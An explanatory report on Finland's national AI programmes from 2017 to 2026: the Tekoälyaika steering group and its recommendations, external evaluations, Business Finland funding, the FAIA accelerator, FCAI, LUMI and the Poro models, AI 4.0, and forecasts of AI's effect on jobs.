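# Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme (Tekoälyaika) and national AI strategy

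## How the programme was set up and what it recommended

Finland's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Programme, called Tekoälyaika ("the age of artificial intelligence") in Finnish, was the country's first national AI programme. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment ran it from May 2017 to June 2019. A steering group of people from business, research and government led the work and produced one of the first national AI strategies in Europe. The strategy consisted of recommendations to ministries, public agencies, companies and universities. The steering group could not enforce these recommendations or fund the organisations that followed them.

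### Why Finland wanted a programme

The government that launched the AI programme, Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's centre-right coalition, took office in 2015 with a policy programme that referred to digitalisation or digital services 16 times but never to AI. The count comes from *Comparison of AI policies and programmes in Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden* (2023), a study by the applied research institutes VTT, RISE and TNO. VTT is owned by the Finnish state. By 2017, Accenture, McKinsey and PwC had all published outlooks on AI, other governments had started to write AI strategies, and many people feared that the technology would cause mass unemployment. AI was now relevant to two of the coalition's concerns, jobs and the competitiveness of Finnish industry.

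On 18 May 2017 Mika Lintilä, the Minister of Economic Affairs, announced that Finland should become a leading country in applying AI, and appointed a steering group to propose how. Finland already had researchers who could develop it. The Academy of Finland, the state's funder of basic research, had supported work on data analytics and machine learning since the 1970s. The experts whom VTT, RISE and TNO interviewed thought that the programme trailed academic research when it began, but that its timing was quite good for industry.

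*Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's final report on the programme, bases the economic case for applying AI on Finland's export industries. The steering group wrote that these industries produced 46% of the value added in the economy and employed about 1.1 million people directly and indirectly, so the whole country would suffer if they fell behind in using AI. Much of Finnish industry sells to other companies, and its problems seldom look like those of Google or Amazon, whose methods need huge amounts of consumer data. The steering group therefore wanted Finnish researchers to work on "small data", meaning AI that can learn from few examples, which existing Finnish companies could use.

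### Who did the work

Pekka Ala-Pietilä, of the packaging company Huhtamäki, chaired the steering group, with Ilona Lundström, a director general at the ministry, as deputy. The other eight members were:

- Samuel Kaski, Aalto University
- Antti Vasara, chief executive of VTT
- Taina Kulmala, Prime Minister's Office
- Ilkka Kivimäki, equity investor
- Merja Fischer, Finnish Leadership Academy
- Jyrki Nurmi, Valmet Automotive
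- Jukka Ryhänen, Combient
- Sonja Ängeslevä, the games company Zynga

A secretariat of seven supported them. Four members came from the ministry, and the others came from VTT, the Ministry of Finance and Business Finland, the state agency that funds company innovation and promotes exports.

Sub-groups did much of the detailed work. Mika Vehviläinen of the engineering company Cargotec chaired the sub-group on expertise and innovations, Kimmo Alkio of the IT company Tieto chaired the one on data and the platform economy, and Osmo Soininvaara of Aalto University chaired the one on the transformation of society and work. An ethics group led by Meeri Haataja of the company Saidot joined them in spring 2018. For the public sector, the steering group relied on DigiNYT, a body that already monitored the government's digitalisation targets and was led by Olli-Pekka Heinonen of the Finnish National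 Agency for Education. In all, more than 100 experts took part. Trade unions sat alongside employers' federations in the group on work but had no seats on the steering group.

The steering group called this arrangement a "network of networks". The programme's budget covered running costs such as events and report writing. According to VTT, RISE and TNO, the programme had no mandate to steer public authorities, funding agencies or regulation. It could therefore act only by making recommendations and encouraging discussion of AI. It also had a fixed end, because the steering group's term ended with that of Sipilä's government.

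### Three reports and eleven key actions

The steering group published its first report, *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on 23 October 2017, five months after its appointment. It contained eight "key actions" and left questions of ethics and security for later. On 20 June 2018 the sub-group led by Soininvaara published *Work in the age of artificial intelligence*, on jobs and skills. The final report came out on 12 June 2019. By then the programme had three more key actions, on work, ethics and security, for a total of eleven.

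The wording below shortens the official titles, and the numbers are the steering group's own.

| Kind of action | Key actions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in companies | 1. Make business more competitive through AI; 3. Make AI quicker and easier to adopt |
| What AI needs in order to spread | 2. Use data effectively in all sectors; 4. Secure top expertise; 5. Make bold decisions and investments; 7. Find new models for collaboration |
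| Public services | 6. Build the world's best public services |
| Finland's standing | 8. Make Finland a forerunner |
| Consequences for society (the later additions) | 9. Prepare for changes in work; 10. Steer AI in a human-centred direction, based on trust; 11. Prepare for security challenges |

Some of these recommendations are goals more than actions. Number 8 restates what Lintilä had originally asked for, and a civil servant could not tell from number 5 which decision to take. VTT, RISE and TNO made the same complaint, saying the recommendations are so general that they remain valid years later but do not guide anyone's decisions.

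The final report is more specific below its headings, for example on public procurement. The steering group had brought together 15 "ecosystems", groups of organisations working on a shared problem. Those in healthcare found that a hospital could spend its own time and money developing a product with a company, and then be legally required to put the finished product out to tender. Unless the parties had settled who owned the results, the hospital might have to pay again for something it had helped to create. The steering group recommended a review of the Public Procurement Act so that public bodies and companies could develop things together, but it named no ministry to carry out the review and set no date.

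The steering group also recommended a "sandbox" for personal data, a restricted trial in which volunteers would consent to new uses of their data while officials worked out what a general law should contain. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already lets people move their data from one holder to another, but only where the holder processes it on the basis of consent or a contract. Public authorities mostly process data because a law requires them to, so the right does not cover the registers that would be most useful for new services. In the steering group's reading, authorities could not offer such transfers voluntarily either. Finland had passed a special act that lets people consent to the release of their records from Koski, the national register of people's studies, but Parliament could hardly pass such an act for every register. The proposal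 was carefully designed, but the recommendation itself again did not say who should carry it out.

One proposal that did find an owner was an accelerator to help established organisations move AI trials into regular use. A team under the data sub-group planned it, and Technology Industries of Finland, an industry association, took charge of running it. Finland's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator (FAIA) opened in August 2018, while the programme was still under way.

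The final report's summary ends with eleven measures for the following 12 months, none of them assigned to a specific ministry. The closest is a request to put ethical principles into practice through AuroraAI, which the Ministry of Finance was already coordinating. The last measure is to monitor implementation of the others. The steering group proposed giving this task to a monitoring group with members from the public and private sectors, or to a broader cooperation forum. In early 2023, VTT, RISE and TNO noted that there was no evaluation or follow-up report on either of Finland's national AI programmes.

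Each key action in the final report opens with a list of "actions taken". These lists mix what the programme started with what other bodies were doing independently of it. The steering group acknowledged this and explained that it wanted an overall picture of AI in Finland, but readers cannot tell from the lists what the programme itself caused.

### The security action

Key action 11 combined security measures with a fair amount of industrial policy. It included a new national cybersecurity strategy, which belonged to the government's Security Committee, and Kyber 2020, a National Emergency Supply Agency programme to help companies withstand cyberattacks. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment added a roadmap for growth in the digital security business, and Business Finland added a funding programme called Digital Trust. The steering group treated security both as a risk for society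 and as a market in which Finnish companies might do well.

Drawing on material by two specialists at the company DIMECC, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment sorted the security risks of AI into three classes:

- **Malicious use of AI.** Someone builds a system in order to influence people or other systems, for example to sway how people vote.
- **Attacks on AI systems.** Someone exploits a weakness in a system that others rely on. Attackers had already fooled software that recognises traffic signs.
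- **Fallible AI.** The system goes wrong without an attacker, for instance because its developers trained it on biased data.

Attacks differ from fallibility in intent. A classifier that makes bad decisions because of bad training data is fallible, unless somebody tampered with the data, in which case it has been attacked. To address both problems, the steering group encouraged "operators within the sector" to start research projects that would develop a "toolbox" of methods for analysing, auditing and protecting AI systems.

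The classes leave out the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems. This concern was far from mainstream policy in 2019, but that has changed. In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. Leaders from 20 countries had joined by the time of the announcement, according to Pekkarinen (2026), *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*.

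The steering group wrote almost nothing about autonomous weapons in the security chapter. It mentioned "autonomous war machines" as one way AI might give an army an advantage, but took no position on whether Finland should seek to limit them. The programme also gave little attention to foreign policy as a whole. Helsinki Times' *Finland sets up expert group to assess AI security risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen set up an expert group on what AI means for foreign and security policy, with recommendations due by the end of November. On 30 November the group delivered its report, *Tekoäly, geopolitiikka ja Suomi* ("AI, geopolitics and Finland"), which Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026) summarises. The experts want Finland to prepare 50 sites for lease to data centre projects,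 and they advise against luring investors with cheap electricity. They also want a data centre team in the Prime Minister's Office, with authority to negotiate with municipalities, that would work with the ministry in charge of technology policy, the grid operator Fingrid and Business Finland. Unlike most recommendations on the 2019 list, this one specifies which bodies would be involved. One of the eight experts, Samuel Kaski, had also sat on the 2017 steering group.

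### What the 2023 comparison found

The fullest external assessment of the programme is a study by VTT, RISE and TNO, which are research organisations in Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands respectively. It is not entirely external, because VTT is Finnish. The researchers read programme documents and evaluations, gathered country rankings and investment figures, and interviewed six people about the Finnish case.

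The researchers credited the programme mainly with bringing AI to the attention of decision-makers in government and business, and thereby probably speeding up adoption "to some extent". That is plausible but hard to verify. The same study describes how consultancies and other governments were pushing AI up the agenda in 2017, so Finnish executives would have heard about it anyway, perhaps a little later. The researchers also wrote that companies' use of AI had grown remarkably since 2017, but not necessarily because of national programmes.

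The interviewees' criticism was harsher. They said the programme produced no coherent national policy that could guide public authorities, let alone companies, and spent so long on analysis that its results risked being out of date when they appeared. They also said its teams came from something of an "inner circle". The membership lists lend this some support, since Kaski and Fischer each sat on the steering group and two of its sub-groups. The interviewees thought the most serious fault was the lack of any mechanism or resources for carrying out the recommendations and monitoring them. According to the researchers, such a mechanism could have allowed the government to commit public administration and healthcare to compatible systems for using AI, or to require public buyers to look for innovative uses of it.

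There was also little continuity between governments. The final report left the next stage to "the Next Government", which was just taking office when the report appeared. The policy programme of the new left-green-centre coalition, led by Antti Rinne and then Sanna Marin, mentioned AI eight times. Six of those mentions concerned threats, ethics and the need for regulation, and none treated AI as a source of productivity or growth. Lintilä, the responsible minister under Sipilä, held the same post again under Marin, but the second national programme he launched in November 2020, AI 4.0, had a new steering group and new goals. The interviewees complained that each programme starts from scratch.

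This verdict may not be impartial, because all six interviewees had contributed to one or both of the programmes they were assessing. For example, Samuli Savo of the forestry company Stora Enso had been in two of the first programme's sub-groups, and Outi Keski-Äijö had managed Business Finland's funding programme for AI. The researchers merged similar statements without naming the speakers, so a reader cannot tell whether a remark about funding came from somebody who gave out the money or somebody who applied for it. VTT also had a stake, since its chief executive, Vasara, sat on the steering group and another VTT employee worked in the secretariat.

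These ties would suggest a favourable report, so its criticism is more believable than its praise. People rarely volunteer that a programme they helped to write had no follow-up. The study's recommendations deserve more caution, because one is to spend more on applied research, which is the work VTT, RISE and TNO are paid to do.

Sweden and the Netherlands gave their strategies little more formal power than Finland did. The Swedish government's 2018 AI statement was also non-binding and came without dedicated money. However, the private Wallenberg foundation had committed about €500 million over 15 years to a Swedish research programme called WASP. Sweden's public AI projects also ran within the ordinary budgets of existing agencies, so the usual audits and evaluations applied to them.

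The Dutch took a different approach: their government's 2019 action plan had no dedicated office, but a coalition of companies, research bodies and other organisations took on part of the work. The coalition began with 65 members and €23.5 million from the economics ministry, and had 250 members by 2021. Its investment arm, AiNed, then received €204.5 million from the National Growth Fund, a tenth of what its planners had first hoped for. Finland was not short of public money for AI by comparison. Business Finland's programme for companies reached a volume of €235 million, including participants' own contributions, but Finland lacked a lasting organisation that tied such money to the strategy.

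### Did Finland become a leader?

A simple way to test Lintilä's goal is to check Finland's positions in international rankings. VTT, RISE and TNO collected these positions over six years.

| Ranking | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI readiness (Oxford Insights) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| AI Vibrancy, national totals (Stanford University) | 22 | 20 | 16 | 18 | 20 | – |
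| Digital economy and society, EU countries only (European Commission) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Finland clearly rose on the readiness index, mostly while the programme was running. On Stanford's index, it rose six places by 2019 and then fell four. The researchers interpreted the table as a whole as showing stability, because everyone else was investing in AI too and even keeping the same place took effort.

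Oxford Insights, a consultancy, combines 42 indicators in its AI index to estimate how prepared a government is to use AI in public services. Stanford's index compares 29 countries on 23 indicators covering academic publications and citations, intellectual property, investment, start-ups and skills. Totals favour large countries, and when Stanford adjusts for population, Finland rises from 20th to 8th, ahead of the Netherlands (12th) and Sweden (14th), which rank above it on the unadjusted list. Investors put about $284 million into Finnish AI start-ups between 2016 and 2020, roughly the Dutch figure and a little over half the Swedish one.

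These rankings don't fully show whether Finland led in applying AI, as Lintilä wanted. A country can score well on readiness while its agencies use little AI, or score badly on patents while its factories use a lot of it. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which placed Finland 13th, counts government strategy as one of its seven areas, so a country may gain points for having a strategy whether or not anyone carries it out. According to the rankings, Finland was among the strongest countries in the EU and in the middle of the field among advanced economies worldwide, much as it had been when the programme began.

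## Support for companies and research

The programme had no funds to give out, so companies received funding from other organisations, mainly Business Finland. At the start of 2018, the agency opened AI Business, a four-year funding programme for AI and digital platforms. It was the agency's largest programme that year.

### How AI Business paid companies

AI Business grew out of the 2017 Augmented Intelligence campaign, according to Business Finland's *Shaping Finland's digital future* (2025). Finland had fewer than 20 AI start-ups at the time, and the agency wanted to increase that number and make Finnish start-ups more competitive through AI and data. Demand was high enough for it to turn the campaign into a full programme, according to the agency's *AI Business program boosted the development, growth, and internationalization*.

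The steering group deserves part of the credit for this. The experts whom VTT, RISE and TNO interviewed thought that the national programme had indirectly given Business Finland "impetus and justification" for spending so much on AI. But the agency was running its own campaign in the year the steering group first met, so it might well have funded AI companies anyway, perhaps less generously.

Business Finland had authority to grant €100 million over the four years. For the first two years it could also lend €60 million as capital loans, which work partly like share capital because a company repays them only after its other debts. Companies competed for these loans through the Growth Engines scheme, which was aimed at platform companies whose services depend on sharing data between many businesses. Five won funding, in fields such as smart mobility and data-based services for buildings. Each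 aimed to generate more than €1 billion in business, exports or investment in Finland.

In 2018 Business Finland put €34 million of public money into 115 projects, or about €296,000 each. By the end of 2021 it counted 347 projects worth €235 million, including what companies and research bodies paid themselves. Business Finland covered roughly half of that total, so the average public share was about €340,000 per project, not far from the 2018 figure.

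Funding went to individual companies, groups of companies and researchers, and public bodies that wanted to buy something new. Business Finland favoured applications of machine learning over research into the technology itself, and speed over careful preparation, because the field was moving fast. According to its slides *AI Business program* (2020), start-ups and smaller companies with significant research projects could also use the computers of CSC, Finland's national computing centre, for free, and the agency introduced companies to possible partners in France, Germany and Japan. VTT, RISE and TNO found that the programme's events did less than hoped to build international cooperation. They also thought that funding hundreds of separate projects had left them isolated from each other, and that a few large projects with a shared goal might have achieved more.

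A second source of public money, the new state development company Vake, had little effect. In its 2019 report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment wrote that Vake was prepared to invest up to €100 million a year in AI if it could find suitable projects. The Marin government later turned Vake into a climate fund.

### Did AI Business raise exports?

Business Finland's main evidence of success is that the combined exports of the small and medium-sized companies in AI Business rose more than 2.5-fold, to about €280 million. That implies they started at no more than about €112 million.

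The figure comes from Business Finland, which gave out the money. VTT, RISE and TNO took it from the funding programme's final report, which the programme's manager, Outi Keski-Äijö, wrote with Julia Reponen in 2022. OECD's *AI Business Program*, an entry in a catalogue of national AI policies, repeats Business Finland's text, including a statement that the companies' staff doubled. The three sources therefore contain a single claim, but they differ slightly on what it covers. Business Finland refers to smaller companies over four years, while VTT, RISE and TNO refer to all participating companies up to the end of 2020 and, in one place, to "Finnish AI companies".

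How companies got into the programme is a bigger problem. AI Business was meant for companies that aimed to grow and sell abroad. Such companies are more likely to apply for funding, and more likely to increase their exports whether or not they receive it. Business Finland compared participants' exports with their own earlier exports, not with those of similar companies outside the programme. VTT, RISE and TNO had no comparison group either, yet they reported the result under the heading "R&D funding programme increased export". A fairer test would compare participants with companies that applied and narrowly missed out, whose names Business Finland presumably has.

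The export figure also doesn't show how the growth was spread across companies. A 2.5-fold rise over four years is about 26% a year, which is fast for an engineering company but fairly ordinary for a successful young software company. RELEX Solutions, a Helsinki company that Business Finland had supported since its start-up phase, had a turnover of €26.4 million in 2017 and was aiming for €60 million in 2019. A handful of companies growing that fast could produce most of the increase while hundreds of other projects added nothing to exports. The funding may well have helped, but the export figure doesn't measure its effect.

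### From trials to regular use: FAIA and the AI index

Only two of the schemes for companies, the FAIA accelerator and a self-assessment table called the AI index, came directly out of the programme's working groups. Both addressed the steering group's early observation that Finnish organisations were running a great many small AI trials, but few became systems that staff or customers used every day.

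FAIA took companies in themed batches, which worked for six months with technology suppliers, start-ups and researchers in three-week "sprints". Each company had its own project, so it could learn from the others without competing with them directly, and the organisers counted on peer pressure to keep every project progressing. FAIA then published each batch's lessons in an "AI Playbook" for other organisations. It also kept a public list of Finland's leading AI companies, chosen by an outside jury, to help companies with a problem find someone to work with.

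The first batch started in October 2018 and worked on Finnish-language speech technology. The telecoms operator Elisa, the media company Alma Media and the retail cooperative S Group joined four suppliers of speech software. One participant wanted a voice-operated customer service available outside office hours, another wanted customers to be able to buy services by voice, and a third wanted speech tools for its own employees. Two more batches followed in March 2019. One tried to build a recommendation system that users could understand and adjust, and the other worked on software that checks purchase contracts against a company's own terms and redrafts the contracts.

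Silo AI, a Finnish AI consultancy, ran FAIA with the support of Technology Industries of Finland. FAIA completed nine rounds with 44 companies before ending in 2021. The steering group had acknowledged in 2019 that the accelerator could not meet the needs of Finnish business as a whole. Experts interviewed by VTT, RISE and TNO said that it served its purpose in "educating and activating people", first in large and mid-sized companies and later in smaller ones. However, FAIA's original purpose was narrower, and neither the experts nor the researchers reported how many trials went into production.

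The AI index lets a company assess how far it has got with AI. The company rates itself separately on its data, technology, internal processes, products, skills and use of AI as a resource. The four levels are "AI awareness", "assisting AI", "integrated AI" and "AI part of identity". For data, a company at the first level has checked that it may legally use its material for AI, and a company at the fourth combines internal and external data in real time. A company doesn't need to reach the fourth level in every area. The working group published the index as a table in June 2018, and a free online version followed that autumn.

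The developers tested the index on nine companies chosen for being advanced, including Nokia, Kone and Wärtsilä. Three of the nine, Cargotec, Tieto and Valmet Automotive, had executives on the steering group or at the head of a sub-group. The index therefore suited companies that already had data and specialists, but was less clearly suited to the many that had neither. A FAIA survey of a wider group found that organisations had less trouble obtaining the technology than seeing what it could do for their business and finding people who understood it.

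### FCAI and the gap between research and companies

The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a joint research centre of Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT, which prepared it in 2018 and launched it at the beginning of 2019. The programme's steering group supported the idea, and one of its members, Samuel Kaski, became FCAI's director. But the partners built the centre, and the Academy of Finland funded it as one of its "flagships".

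Published figures for FCAI's budget range from €8.3 million to €360 million. They differ because they cover different periods and different kinds of money.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8.3 million | The Academy's first flagship grant | 2019–2022 | Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment |
| €20 million | All flagship money from the Academy | Apparently 2019–2026 | VTT, RISE and TNO |
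| €250 million | Early forecast of funding from all sources | Eight years from 2019 | Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment |
| €360 million | Later estimate of the partners' AI projects and other resources | 2019–2026 | VTT, RISE and TNO |
| About €60 million a year | Volume of research linked to FCAI | Halfway through the eight years | VTT, RISE and TNO |

Flagship money is therefore about 6% of the €360 million. The rest comes from the partners' own funds, Business Finland, the EU, companies and other Academy grants, and much of it would have funded AI research in Finland even without FCAI. Eight years at €60 million would come to €480 million, so the yearly figure fits the total only if spending began well below €60 million.

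FCAI brings together the research groups of about 60 professors, who published 1,270 peer-reviewed papers in its first three years. In 2021, experts appointed by the Academy rated it well and recommended funding for the next period. FCAI had met or exceeded its targets for papers, project volume and cooperation with companies, but had fallen short on patent applications and start-ups. These results come from a comparison whose lead author, Heikki Ailisto of VTT, sits on FCAI's steering group. He is responsible there for its impact on industry and society, so the shortfall he reports in that area is easier to believe.

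The lack of patents and start-ups fits a wider complaint about funding. VTT, RISE and TNO found too little money for adapting promising methods to practical problems, the stage between the Academy's basic research and the product development that Business Finland supports. Business Finland had begun to fund joint research by companies and universities, but only on a small scale. The researchers also complained that senior scientists spend a large share of their time applying for grants.

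The effect varied by industry. Makers of machinery, medicines and chemicals worked well with Finnish AI researchers, often together with scientists from their own fields. Software companies got little from that research and mostly applied tools from American and Chinese technology companies to tasks such as predicting faults or optimising a process. According to the study, the funding gap is only part of the reason; European software companies are also small, their market is divided by language and regulation, and the EU has no good way to fund fast, large software projects.

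The Academy's ICT 2023 programme spent about €60 million on computer science from 2014 onwards, but only about a tenth of that was clearly for AI or machine learning. In 2020 an evaluation panel named machine learning as the clearest example of a major trend that the programme had underplayed.

### LUMI, Poro and Viking

Finnish researchers and companies have since built some AI tools of their own, thanks largely to LUMI, a supercomputer in a former paper mill in the northern town of Kajaani. EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputing, chose the site in June 2019, just as the steering group was finishing its work. CSC runs the machine, which was the fastest in Europe when it opened in 2022. The EU paid half of its budget of about €200 million, and Finland and other European countries paid the rest. LUMI was not an achievement of the programme, but the steering group did list investment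 in computing infrastructure among its "actions taken", including a separate €37 million scheme run by the Ministry of Education and Culture.

Silo AI and TurkuNLP, a language technology group at the University of Turku, used LUMI to train two families of open language models, which anyone can download and adapt. Poro ("reindeer") has 34 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. There is far too little Finnish text to train a model of that size well, so the developers added English text and computer code, for a total of about a trillion word fragments. Poro handled Finnish better than earlier open models did. Viking, which they began to release in 2024, comes in three sizes and also covers Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Both families are small and dated by the standards of late 2026, but building them gave people in Finland experience of training large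 models.

The programme's influence on Silo AI was also indirect at most. The company had received start-up funding from Business Finland's Growth Engines scheme and gained contacts across Finnish industry by running FAIA. The experts interviewed by VTT, RISE and TNO said the funding had played a significant part in making it the largest specialised AI consultancy in the Nordic countries, though one of those experts, Tero Ojanperä, had founded the company. In 2024 the American chipmaker AMD, whose processors LUMI uses, bought Silo AI for about $665 million.

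### AI 4.0 and smaller industrial companies

AI Business and FAIA mostly reached companies that were already interested in AI. The second national programme, AI 4.0, targeted small and medium-sized manufacturers, which were harder to reach. Its name combines AI with "Industry 4.0", a term for the digitalisation of factories. The programme also covered quantum computing, 5G and 6G networks, and robotics. Jussi Herlin, of the family that controls the lift maker Kone, led its steering group from November 2020.

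Its central idea was the "twin transition", in which industry becomes digital and cuts its environmental impact at the same time. The steering group did not assume that one leads to the other. In *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme* (2022), the final report, it warned that digital technology has a massive carbon footprint of its own and that the two changes are "not automatically linked". It set three goals for the years up to 2030:

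- strengthen research, development and investment in key technologies
- help smaller industrial companies to acquire digital skills and adopt technologies that speed up both transitions
- make Finland an international frontrunner in the twin transition

Eleven measures accompanied the goals. For smaller manufacturers, the steering group proposed "digital agents" to advise them, peer learning groups, and an "Industry 5.0" programme. Another measure was to help companies use high-performance computing.

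Herlin's group tried to avoid one of the first programme's faults by attaching indicators to its plan and proposing a permanent roundtable to continue the work. It published the final report in December 2022, although the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland to become a winner in a dual transition* (2021) had scheduled the programme to run until March 2023. A parliamentary election followed in April 2023, and a new government took office that summer.

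There is little evidence of what AI 4.0 achieved. When VTT, RISE and TNO noted that the programme had not been evaluated, its final report was only about ten weeks old, which was too soon for any effect on factories to show. The programme's main goals run to 2030 and depend on companies, funding agencies and later governments. Even if smaller manufacturers become cleaner and more digital by then, it will be hard to separate the effect of AI 4.0 from that of energy prices or better software.

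### Policy for companies under the Orpo government

Under Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's right-wing coalition, in office since June 2023, Business Finland has again used a campaign to fund AI in companies, this time for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *Over 250 AI projects in two years* reports that the agency held talks with more than 500 companies and funded about 250 projects. The agency was especially pleased with its call for "proof of concept" projects, small trials of whether an idea works. Such trials are cheap and quick to start, but many Finnish companies were stuck at this stage in 2018.

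On 15 June 2026 Liikenne- ja viestintäministeriö, the Ministry of Transport and Communications, published *Digipaneelin loppuraportti*, the final report of an expert panel on digital policy. The panel said Finland must turn its strong position in digitalisation into economic growth, and recommended measures on digitalisation, the data economy and new technologies. Lintilä had started the first AI programme for much the same reason nine years earlier, so the panel was also admitting that Finland's good digital rankings had not brought the growth politicians wanted.

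Two weeks later, Computer Weekly's *Finland bets industrial recovery on health AI, maths and quantum* (2026) described a more selective plan to revive industry by concentrating national resources on those three fields, led by what its backers call the "world's first" national AI model. The plan is close to the 2019 advice of the first steering group, which wrote that Finland's limited investments could matter globally only if they went to a few carefully chosen areas. It differs clearly from AI Business, which spread its money over 347 projects. A small country that concentrates on three fields may choose the wrong ones, and the plan is too recent to have shown results.

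Finland still has no single minister in charge of technology policy. Technology Industries of Finland (Teknologiateollisuus), the association behind FAIA, called for a minister for technology and digital affairs in *Mikä Suomen teknologiapolitiikassa mättää* (2026) ("What is wrong with Finland's technology policy"). Later in October 2026 its experts read the new programmes of five political parties and found rare agreement on funding research and innovation. According to *Puolueet löysivät tekoälyn, mutta kuka johtaisi teknologiapolitiikkaa?* (2026) ("The parties have found AI, but who would lead technology policy?"), none of the five addressed who should lead technology policy or the use of public procurement to help companies export. The association represents companies that would benefit from both, but its point about leadership matches the criticism of the 2017 programme.

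Companies have meanwhile taken up AI quickly. In spring 2026, 55% of them used it, up from 38% a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Among companies with at least 100 employees the share was 83%. The agency's longer Finnish release, *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), gives figures by industry:

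| Industry | Companies using AI, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publishing, content production, telecoms and IT services | 96% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 79% |
| Wholesale trade | 71% |
| Transport and storage | 36% |
| Construction | 32% |

The share of companies using AI rose by 17 percentage points in one year, long after the first programme ended, probably more because of cheap, ready-made tools than any Finnish strategy. The most common uses were analysing written text (44% of companies) and generating images, video or sound (35%). Statistics Finland counts both chatbots and assembly-line robots as AI, so the 55% figure indicates how widespread AI is but not how much companies depend on it. The agency also found that only 27% of companies had written guidelines for using AI, a rough sign of maturity. The share was 68% among companies with at least 100 employees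 and 16% among those with 10 to 19.

In a survey by the employers' federation EK (2026), three in four responding members used AI or machine learning, most of them to make their existing operations more efficient. Only 11% said they were creating new business with it.

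## Work, skills and the Elements of AI course

The programme's working group on jobs, led by Osmo Soininvaara, expected AI to change almost all Finnish jobs but destroy few. *Tekoälyajan työ* ("Work in the age of artificial intelligence"; Koski and Husso, 2018) collected the group's conclusions in chapters on employment, the labour market, skills and ethics. Different members wrote each chapter, and recommendations needed only majority support.

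### The 2018 forecast

Soininvaara compared AI to electricity, which came to be used almost everywhere. The group thought AI would usually take over some of the tasks in a job and leave the rest to people. Finnish jobs seemed safer than those in many countries because only about 9% of them consisted of easily automated routine work in 2015, compared with about 30% in Germany.

Forecasts of job losses varied widely at the time, partly because researchers measured different things. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford rated whole occupations and estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk within about 20 years. A similar analysis for Finland put the share at a third. A 2016 OECD study assessed the separate tasks within jobs instead and put the share at 9% across 21 countries and under 7% in Finland.

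The consultancy McKinsey expected AI to eliminate about 15% of Finnish jobs by 2030 and advised the country to prepare to retrain a million people, more than a third of the workforce. Soininvaara pointed out that Finland had lost jobs faster than that in earlier decades. Most of those workers had moved into better-paid work, however, while many people who lost an occupation to AI might have to accept lower pay.

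The group worried more about a mismatch between skills and jobs. McKinsey predicted that the highly educated share of the workforce would rise from 44% in 2016 to 51% in 2030, yet Finland's level of education had stopped rising in the 1990s. Employers could therefore run short of specialists while people with little education found no work. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment added in 2019 that AI can also make skilled work easier, which can expose skilled workers to more competition. For example, taxi drivers who know the streets lose that advantage when other drivers can use a navigation device.

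The group relied on the economic theory of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their model, a machine that takes over a task reduces the demand for labour. It also makes products cheaper, which leaves households with more to spend and so creates work elsewhere. Technology can also bring new tasks for people. Companies still automate more than is good for society, because they ignore the costs to the workers they replace. The group therefore wanted public innovation funding to go to new kinds of production rather than faster automation. This was unusual in a programme that mostly encouraged companies to adopt AI sooner.

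### Where the 9% came from

Soininvaara took the 9% and 30% from an unpublished paper by three Hungarian researchers. *Creative workers in Europe* (Makó, Illéssy and Borbély, 2018) describes the method, and *Disrupting Effects of Automation* (Makó and Illéssy) gives the 2015 results as 9% for Finland, 29% for Germany and 24% for the EU. The data come from the European Working Conditions Survey, which involves interviews with almost 40,000 people every five years.

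The researchers used six questions from the survey. Does the job involve solving problems, learning new things or doing complex tasks? Can employees use their own ideas, choose their methods and decide the order of their tasks? A statistical procedure then sorted the answers into three clusters:

| Type of job | Thinking and learning | Freedom | Finland, 2015 | Germany, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
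| Creative | High | High | 73% | 49% |
| Constrained problem-solving | High | Low | 18% | 23% |
| Taylorised | Low | Low | 9% | 29% |

"Taylorised" refers to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who split factory work into simple, prescribed steps. Makó and Illéssy assumed these jobs were the most exposed to automation, but none of the six questions was about whether a machine could do the work. The researchers also left out organisations with fewer than ten employees, and education and health care, which employ many Finns. Their 2010 sample had 12,161 employees in 27 countries, or about 450 per country. If the 2015 sample was similar, the Finnish 9% was a few dozen people.

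The more serious problem is the assumption about routine work, which goes back to the economist David Autor. He argued that computers take over tasks whose rules somebody can write down, while people keep those that depend on judgement and unspoken know-how. Makó and Illéssy noted that this holds only until machines can learn. Machines could already learn by 2018, and some of Soininvaara's group knew that the assumption no longer held. The chapter on employment warned that learning systems would also affect non-routine office and expert work, which earlier research had expected to grow. The programme's final report nevertheless repeated the 9% figure as a reason to expect few job losses.

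How routine a job is has since become a poor guide to its exposure to AI, because language models can write, translate and program. Makó and Illéssy would probably have classed many of the people who do such work as creative. In *Occupational Exposure to Text- and Code-Generating Artificial Intelligence in Finland*, Kauhanen, Pajarinen and Rouvinen estimated that 19% of Finnish employment is in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed to language models. They expected relatively few of those jobs to face heavy disruption. But a country where 73% of jobs are classed as "creative" may be more exposed to language models than one where many people work on assembly lines.

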